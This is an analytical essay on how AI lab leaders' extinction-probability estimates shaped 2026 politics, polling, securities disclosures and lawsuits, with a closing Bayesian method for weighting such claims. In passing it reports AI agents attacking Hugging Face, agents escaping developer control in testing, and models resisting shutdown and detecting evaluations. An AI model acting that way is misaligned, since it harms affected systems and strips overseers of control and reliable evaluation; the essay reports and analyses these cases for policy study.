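Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions as a permanent ban and a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The announcement made before Coxon resigned had already included both, along with the proposal to imprison offenders for up to 20 years. The uproar doesn't seem to have changed the bill much.

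Sanders used Coxon's post to interest other senators. On 9 September he invited them to a private briefing the following week in a letter that referred to the post (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders promised a discussion of "this recent incident", which could mean either the resignation or the attack.

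Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, is the clearest example of a politician repeating a probability. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. At about the same time, he told people that Musk had put the chance of humanity's destruction at 10–20%. The estimate Cruz repeated was older than Hubinger's and came from a chief executive he had spoken to.

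Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. In a letter to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and others, he noted that some people feared "the end of humanity" while others saw "marketing hype" before the companies sold shares. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote. His argument is meant to hold whether the probability of extinction is high or close to zero. That helps build a coalition, but it leaves open how strict the treaty should be, which surely depends on who is right about the danger.

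President Trump dismissed the warnings on 13 September, telling reporters that "very negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen". He conceded that "we could put guardrails". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's objection that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Given what Trump had said sixteen days earlier, an extinction estimate probably did not persuade him. Amodei's proposal and the July attack are more plausible influences. The White House also agreed that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

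OpenAI made the next big proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested setting the limit in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Whatever its faults, an inspector with access to a model can measure its perplexity. Nobody could enforce a limit that applied once the chance of extinction passed 10%, because the company and the regulator would each have their own estimate.

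### Would politicians have responded anyway?

Much of what happened in September had begun by July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its own training, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei also signed. In early August, the government introduced voluntary security reviews of advanced models before release.

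Amodei and Altman had therefore both shown support for pacing before Hubinger gave his number. The uproar may have led Amodei to publish sooner, but he had probably spent more than four days on his three-part plan, which included a commitment to let evaluators into his company.

By the time senators spoke up about AI in September, voters had already turned against the industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. Most Americans came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, according to polls. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict construction.

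Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with earlier departures over safety. The table adds the probability, if any, that went with each one.

| When | Who left | Probability | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | 10–20% | newspaper interview |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | none | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | none | about 1 million |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | none, then Hubinger's >10% | 169 million |

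Hinton's case suggests that a number from a famous scientist isn't enough by itself. Amodei's case is stronger evidence. He gave his 25% in September 2025, and a year later a less senior person at the same company gave a lower figure and got a far larger reaction. The two were describing different events, and the later "kill all humans" is much plainer than Amodei's "really, really badly". But if politicians had been responding to the size of the probability, they should have responded more strongly to Amodei.

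Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. His reply gave a percentage, but it also showed that the person responsible for alignment research agreed with Coxon, who had just quit in protest. Marks and another colleague, Joe Benton, also supported Coxon, without giving numbers. Hubinger's reply might have spread nearly as far without the 10%, because it was an admission from inside the company.

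Chance could also explain part of the difference in reach. Lichtenberg draws on the economists' idea of an information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own judgement once enough others have visibly made up their minds. A post that happens to get enough attention early on can then spread far more widely than an almost identical one. The lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe a related process, the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Either process can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

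### What would show that the numbers mattered

The best evidence would be a politician who changed position after hearing a probability and gave it as the reason. Researchers could search speeches, letters and the findings at the start of bills from before and after 8 September, and record whether each cites a percentage, an incident or an insider's warning. If the percentages turned up mainly among people like Sanders, who already wanted a ban, that would suggest politicians were using them to support an existing view. Briefing notes that staff wrote for undecided senators would be more revealing than public speeches, because politicians often choose their public reasons after making up their minds.

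An experiment could test whether voters react to the probability itself or to the fact that an insider is frightened. Researchers would show randomly chosen groups of voters the same post with the risk given as 1%, 10% or 50%, or with no figure. Support for a ban would rise steadily with the figure if the number mattered, and would be the same at 1% as at 50% if voters were reacting only to the insider's fear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 60% to 65%, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group.

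They could also give half of each group a paragraph about the attack on Hugging Face. A probability may have little effect until an incident makes it believable, which would fit the history, since Hinton and Amodei gave their figures before anything like the attack had happened. However, because this kind of experiment tests voters rather than senators, it could only show what politicians might expect their voters to think.

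### What polls and surveys have found

Most Americans say they are worried about AI and human survival, but the polls don't show that lab leaders' numbers caused that worry. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 30% could both reasonably answer "somewhat concerned." YouGov asked a different question in July 2023, so the two results can't show a trend. They do suggest that a large majority was open to the idea that AI could threaten human survival three years before Hubinger's post.

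In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. That is strong support for slowing down, but people can want slower AI because they worry about extinction, their jobs or their electricity bills.

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came closer to measuring persuasion at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely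 unimpeded.

About 180 people attended and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most didn't change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
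| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

A split of 29 to 6 is far too uneven to be chance. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he wants, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual in starting with a median of about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Soares was in effect measuring his own success, though he and Kestin acknowledge the other limits.

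The differences by familiarity are still informative. Newcomers moved most, while the self-described experts did not move upwards, though only two of the ten experts changed their answers. If the same holds in politics, extinction arguments should most affect legislators who have never thought about them, and Coxon's post probably reached many such legislators. However, the audience heard an hour of argument, whereas Hubinger's readers saw a few sentences and a number.

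### Do extinction numbers distract people, or numb them?

Critics have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Nature made this argument in a June editorial that year, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The worry is reasonable, because legislators have limited time and a company may prefer a debate about superintelligence to one about bias in the product it sells now.

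Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about legislators, who may have time to legislate on only one of two problems they care about equally.

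Sanders's record suggests that the two concerns can support each other. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The first finding in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is that experts and industry leaders "have warned about catastrophic consequences". He used warnings about catastrophe to argue for a measure that would also please people worried about their electricity bills.

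Another complaint is that these statements numb the public. A reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote that each new doomsday post leaves the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took Hubinger's post as something close to a threat. That reading is understandable when a company's employee announces that its product might kill everyone, and it shifts the discussion from the size of the risk to whether the company has the right to impose it.

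The Harvard survey gives a little evidence that high estimates don't numb people. As the audience's estimates rose, so did the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, from 73% to 85%. They answered within minutes of the event, though, and numbness might take months of alarming headlines to set in. Axios conceded that the warnings were impossible to validate, but defended publishing them because it thought members of Congress needed to know that the people building AI saw catastrophe as possible.

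In his November essay, Amodei objected to treating such numbers as fixed odds. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. His own 25% estimate is slightly inconsistent with this, since he gave it without conditions. But his argument is useful to legislators, who most need to know how much a particular law would lower the risk.

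The case for an American pause depends on how much it would reduce the chance of extinction. An adviser who thinks a pause would cut that chance from 4% to 1% has a stronger case for one than an adviser who thinks it would cut it from 10% to 9% because Chinese labs would carry on. The Treasury's remark about China was an argument about the size of this reduction, and so was Amodei's claim that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023 but could achieve a great deal now. Hubinger's 10% can't settle either argument, because a legislator would need estimates of the risk both with and without a pause, and he gave only one figure.

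## What happens when a number meets securities law and the courts?

Amodei ran almost no legal risk when he gave a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly" in September 2025. He was giving a personal opinion at a summit, and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public. Thirteen months later the company published its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to buyers of its shares. Federal law lets those buyers sue over any important falsehood in it. Journalists quoted the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but no percentage. In November 2026, four non-profits cited Amodei's 25% in a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic and its rivals from building new models.

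### What an investor can sue over

An investor who sues over an interview usually does so under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. The investor has to prove that the speaker made a false or misleading statement about something material (important to a reasonable investor) and either knew it was false or was reckless about it. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

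Courts dismiss legal claims based on vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Musk's remark in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great is too vague to sue over. The phrase "really, really badly" is almost as vague, even with a percentage attached.

More specific forecasts can qualify for a safe harbour that Congress created in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It protects a company that labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. It also protects a company if the investor can't show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. But Congress excluded companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The first exclusion applied to Amodei's 25%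 estimate, and the second applied to Anthropic's prospectus.

Anthropic can use the safe harbour for forward-looking statements now that its shares are trading, but probably not for a p(doom). The Act defines these statements mainly as forecasts of a company's finances, its plans and its future economic performance. That covers a forecast of Anthropic's revenue in 2028 but not a forecast of human extinction.

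A prospectus carries much more liability than an interview. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, included an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove anyone lied. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing they investigated properly, but the company can't. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so if a misstatement halved the value of the shares it sold, buyers could claim about $40 billion.

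| Where the forecast appears | Main federal rule | Is the company liable for an honest factual mistake? | Does the 1995 safe harbour apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview before the company lists | Rule 10b-5 | no | no |
| Prospectus for a first share sale | Section 11 | yes | no |
| Interview or report after listing | Rule 10b-5 | no | yes, if the forecast is on the Act's list |

### When is an opinion misleading?

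A p(doom) is an opinion, and in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) the Supreme Court decided how Section 11 of the Securities Act applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

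Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that an opinion is an untrue statement of fact if the company doesn't really hold it or supports it with a false fact, but a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. A sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. But a company need not reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

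Suppose Anthropic had written in its prospectus, "We believe there is a 25% chance that AI goes really, really badly." That sentence would be false if the company's leaders privately believed the chance was 5% or 50%, but a good outcome wouldn't make it false. It could also mislead investors if they assumed someone had calculated the figure, when it was Amodei's gut feeling. One researcher's dissenting estimate wouldn't matter much, but it would matter if most of the senior staff thought the chance was far higher.

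The meaning of "we believe" would also be unclear here. Omnicare could ask its lawyers for a view and adopt it. Anthropic's thousands of employees define catastrophe differently and assign it different probabilities, and the company has no procedure for combining their estimates into one number.

### Why companies go quiet before a share sale

The Securities Act forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it publicly files its registration statement, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. If the company breaks this rule, buyers can demand their money back. Anthropic therefore announced very little when it submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June 2026. It cited the rule that permits such notices and said it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October, it named the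 stock exchange and said where to get a prospectus.

A confidential draft doesn't count as a public filing, so the uproar over Hubinger's extinction estimate and Amodei's essay on pacing AI both fell in the strictest period. Another SEC rule protects what a company says more than 30 days before it files, provided the company doesn't mention the share sale. Hubinger posted about 47 days before the filing, and Amodei published his essay 44 days before. A warning that AI may kill everyone also seems unlikely to attract buyers for AI shares, although people who regard such warnings as marketing have reason to disagree.

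In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's share sale. Google added the interview to its prospectus as an appendix, which exposed the company to Section 11 liability for what the founders had said. If Amodei had given a magazine his p(doom) in early November 2026, Anthropic's lawyers might have had to consider doing the same.

### What Anthropic told investors

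Soon after Hubinger's post, Semafor called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) and wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would word it. A risk factor is a passage in a prospectus about what could harm the company or its investors. By late September, Reuters had seen a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. According to its account, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the draft had roughly 80 pages of risk factors and 48 pages about the business.

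Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Extinction accounts for only a small part of this. The section also covers a dispute with the Pentagon and an unusual system of shareholder voting. The risk factors for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words.

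In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk even "within our organization". The passages on catastrophe that Nolan and The Straits Times quote contain no probability, and Nolan took the 10–25% figure from Amodei's public remarks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice".

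How Anthropic describes worries about AI to investors has legal consequences. If it says that some people are worried, including some of its own staff, it is stating a fact that Hubinger's post is enough to prove. It would take on more legal risk by saying that those people are right, or how likely they are to be right.

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both descriptions are fair, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what its own people say elsewhere.

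The prospectus contains facts that an investor could not have learned from the 25% figure. Anthropic disclosed that its models may show "self-preserving behaviours", including attempts to "resist shutdown", and that they may notice when they are being evaluated, which limits how well Anthropic can judge their safety. It warned that its ability to measure whether models share its aims may get worse, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An analyst can follow up by asking how often models notice they are being tested, or how much insurance Anthropic has bought. However, the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to The Straits Times.

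### Why lawyers write "could"

SEC rules require a company to describe its material risks but not to say how likely they are. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. For a company worth $1 trillion, even a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 billion, which investors would want to know about. Anthropic therefore had to include the warning whether its leaders put the chance at 1% or 25%, so investors can't tell from the warning which estimate the leaders hold.

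A warning that something "could" happen stays true when the evidence changes, but a company that printed a percentage would have to consider amending it every time its leaders changed their minds before the sale. If Anthropic had printed 10% and a disaster followed, investors might argue that its leaders knew the real risk was higher, and victims might argue that 10% was already far too high for the company to carry on.

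The word doesn't protect a company from everything. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused the data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic seems to have been careful on this point, writing that "bad actors have already conducted" cyberattacks using AI. Its lawyers also kept working on the subject after the first public filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found new text on AI safety in an amendment from early November.

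### The attempts to stop the listing

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the day after the public filing. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that she was deeply worried by the risks Anthropic had disclosed and wanted answers by 3 November. She asked whether its safety controls were keeping up with its models, how raising money from the public would affect the danger, and how much of its growth came from customers with no financial ties to it. The headline of Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026) reflects her financial concerns.

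Three House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on the same day, asking for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or bypassed safeguards. They also asked to be told of any new incident within 48 hours, or within 24 if it affected critical infrastructure. A company can count such incidents, and a false answer about them would be much easier to expose than a false p(doom).

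Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had fully answered the safety concerns it had itself raised, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. The city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, so he had little leverage as a shareholder. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, wanted the regulator to step in, but he opened with the company's accounts, citing nearly $900 billion of spending commitments and 2026 results that had not been formally audited.

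The SEC had no power to block the sale just because AI is dangerous. It can refuse or suspend a registration that is incomplete or false, but it doesn't judge whether an investment is good for buyers or for anyone else. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities" or vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus. The SEC evidently let the registration take effect, since Anthropic could not legally have sold its shares in November otherwise.

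DMNews objected that securities law entitles only share buyers to this warning, although everyone else faces the same danger. Section 11 does limit claims to investors who lose money because of a misleading risk factor, so a neighbour whose hospital loses power in an AI cyberattack can't sue under it.

### The non-profits' lawsuit

People who don't own shares have to use other laws. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance,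 a harm to the health or comfort of the community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the non-profits call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with incidents, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and then turns to the companies' own words. The plaintiffs allege that the companies "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. Their opening survey of statements covers all five companies, but the only percentage in it is Amodei's 25%, which he gave as the chance of things going badly, not of extinction.

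They also stretch two quotations. They write that the threat Amodei had in mind includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source is a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the figure. They write that Anthropic gave its warning about insurance "just this week" in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but Nolan had already quoted the same words from the October version. Neither mistake is serious, but the defendants' lawyers will surely notice the first.

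A chief executive's forecast is useful evidence of what the company knew. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance finding against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, partly because they had known it was hazardous. If a chief executive has put the chance of disaster at one in four, the company would find it hard to claim that it had not considered the risk.

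Amodei's 25% estimate is weak evidence that the danger is that large. He would have to explain in court how he arrived at it, and a judge who heard that it was a personal guess would probably give more weight to expert witnesses. The estimate also doesn't show which company would cause the disaster, or how much a court order would reduce the chance of one.

California's rules of evidence further limit how the plaintiffs can use the number. A court normally excludes an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts, but can admit it against a company if the speaker had authority to speak for that company. Amodei's 25% should therefore be admissible against Anthropic, but not against Google or Meta. Hubinger was giving a personal opinion, so a judge might refuse to treat his estimate as Anthropic's. The plaintiffs could still use it to show that Anthropic had been warned.

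The plaintiffs also have to show that they themselves have been harmed, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. They say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may be stronger than it looks.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

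Lab leaders' calls to slow down AI can also lead to lawsuits. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company after Amodei, Altman and Musk all spoke in favour of pacing AI in September. The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to hold back progress. Federal antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and public statements in favour of the same policy don't alone amount to an agreement. But a lawyer reading both complaints could reasonably advise a chief executive to avoid the subject.

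### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI that month, and his case hardly depends on anyone's forecast. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about the July attack on Hugging Face, which he says lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not secured. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

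Bonta relies most on OpenAI's assurances. He says the company told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and that neither was true. A court can check these claims against OpenAI's records for the weeks before the attack, but no records could show whether an estimated 25% chance of catastrophe was correct.

Warnings have a smaller part in the case. Bonta notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him argue that it should have foreseen this one. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He cites no odds in making his case, and they would add little. To show that an attack was foreseeable, he needs to show that OpenAI knew such attacks could happen, and a decade of warnings is better evidence of that than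 a percentage would be.

Other states had already sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, mainly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause has since ended, and Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. In October eight more states sued, asking courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

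### California's rule on statements about catastrophe

California also regulates this kind of statement directly through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

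The Act exempts a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. Similarly, under *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company had no proper basis for it.

SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. When Altman called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" in July 2026, he did not address the risk that OpenAI's models might contribute to one of these smaller incidents.

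Another reason most p(doom) figures probably fall outside the rule is that it applies to risk from a developer's own models, while Amodei's 25%, for example, was about the future of AI in general. A company is more likely to break the rule by claiming that its models can't help anyone build a weapon, or that it constantly watches its test agents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of making claims like the one about watching test agents, but on the front of his complaint he names the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53.

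### Does liability make leaders careful or silent?

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that liability can improve what a company discloses while discouraging it from giving numbers. The lawyers had good reasons to leave out a percentage that nobody could defend, and the same law pushed the company to describe how its models misbehave. Lang and Lundholm found a similar pattern in ordinary share offerings, where companies disclosed more but did not issue more forecasts.

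The lawsuits could have a worse effect, because they make high estimates the most expensive to state. Suppose publishing a high p(doom) adds one percentage point to a company's chance of losing a $1 billion case. Publishing that number would cost the company an expected $10 million, while its chief executive could say "very low" or "not zero" at no cost.

If the most worried leaders stopped giving estimates for that reason, the published figures would become misleadingly reassuring. Suppose five of ten leaders put the risk at 5% and the other five at 25%, for an average of 15%. If four of the leaders at 25% stop giving numbers, the average of the remaining figures falls to about 8%, although nobody has changed their mind.

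There is little sign so far that lawsuits or securities law have stopped lab leaders from giving numbers. Christiano gave his two estimates in November, the same month the non-profits sued the OpenAI Foundation, where he is a board member. Musk has mostly been vague since SpaceX sold shares in June, but he cited a 10% risk on Chinese television in September. Amodei's best-known figure dates from September 2025. The lawsuits can't explain why he didn't repeat it over the following year, though preparations for Anthropic's share sale might.

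SB 53 partly guards against silence by also requiring disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The Act protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or their managers, but it doesn't cover social media posts like Hubinger's.

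A company can meet all these requirements without stating any probability. Legislators who want honest estimates could require companies to give probabilities for defined events and limit how plaintiffs may use them. California has a similar protection for hospitals. In most lawsuits, plaintiffs cannot use the records of committees that review doctors' work, so that the reviewers will speak frankly. This deprives injured patients of some of their best evidence, and limiting the use of AI companies' estimates would do the same to people harmed by AI systems.

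## How much weight should a lab leader's number get?

A lab leader's number deserves some weight even when the leader gains by saying it. To decide how much, a listener needs to start from someone else's estimate and judge how likely the leader would have been to say the same thing if it were false. For most statements by lab leaders, the adjustment to that estimate is fairly small.

### Updating on a statement

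Nobody can check a chief executive's claim that AI will soon be smarter than any of us, so the listener has to restate it, perhaps as "before 2029, some AI system will outperform the best human experts at virtually all tasks". The wording matters a great deal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rephrasing a question without changing the definition could also move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

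The listener then needs a starting probability from someone other than the speaker. Suppose it is 20%. The remaining inputs are two guesses: how likely the chief executive would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first guess divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a chief executive who is raising money would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. A listener who previously gave the claim a 20% chance starts with odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, so the confident announcement raises the listener's probability from 20% to 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%.

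A statement against the speaker's interest can shift a reader's estimate much more. The same claim might come from the head of a company that charges for office software per human user and would lose most of its customers if the claim were true. That person might admit it with probability 0.5 if it were true, but perhaps only 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises a prior estimate of 20% to 56%.

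All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| What the listener hears | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who gains by making the claim makes it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A more scrupulous leader makes it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| A leader who would make it regardless makes it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Someone makes it against their own interest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 56% |
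| The leader in the top row is asked, and won't make it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |

If a lab leader would nearly always make a claim when it was true, refusing to make it is stronger evidence against the claim than making it would be in its favor. People who track lab leaders' statements should therefore notice when a leader stops repeating a forecast, though the leader may only be following a lawyer's advice before a share sale.

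The result depends heavily on guesses about the leader's honesty. Someone who thinks the leader would make the claim 30% of the time if it were false ends up at 43%, while someone who thinks 90% stays at 20%. The calculation shows that these two people disagree about the leader's character and incentives, not about AI, but it can't settle that disagreement.

What Amodei says in 2025 about the risk of AI killing everyone in 2035 can only reflect evidence that already exists. The claim to test should therefore be about that evidence, for example that a careful outsider who had seen everything inside the lab would put the risk above 10%. A leader who has seen alarming test results is more likely to say 25% than one who hasn't. But if a leader has seen nothing that the public hasn't, their number should get no more weight than any other well-read person's.

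A shortcut is to take a weighted geometric average of the leader's odds and the independent forecasters' odds. Suppose independent forecasters put an event at 5%, a leader puts it at 25%, and the listener gives the leader one-fifth of the weight. The odds are 1/19 and 1/3, so the combined odds are (1/19)^0.8 × (1/3)^0.2, or about 0.076, which is a probability of about 7%. Applying a likelihood ratio of about 1.45 to the 5% gives the same result, so giving a leader one-fifth of the weight is close to the treatment in the table's top row.

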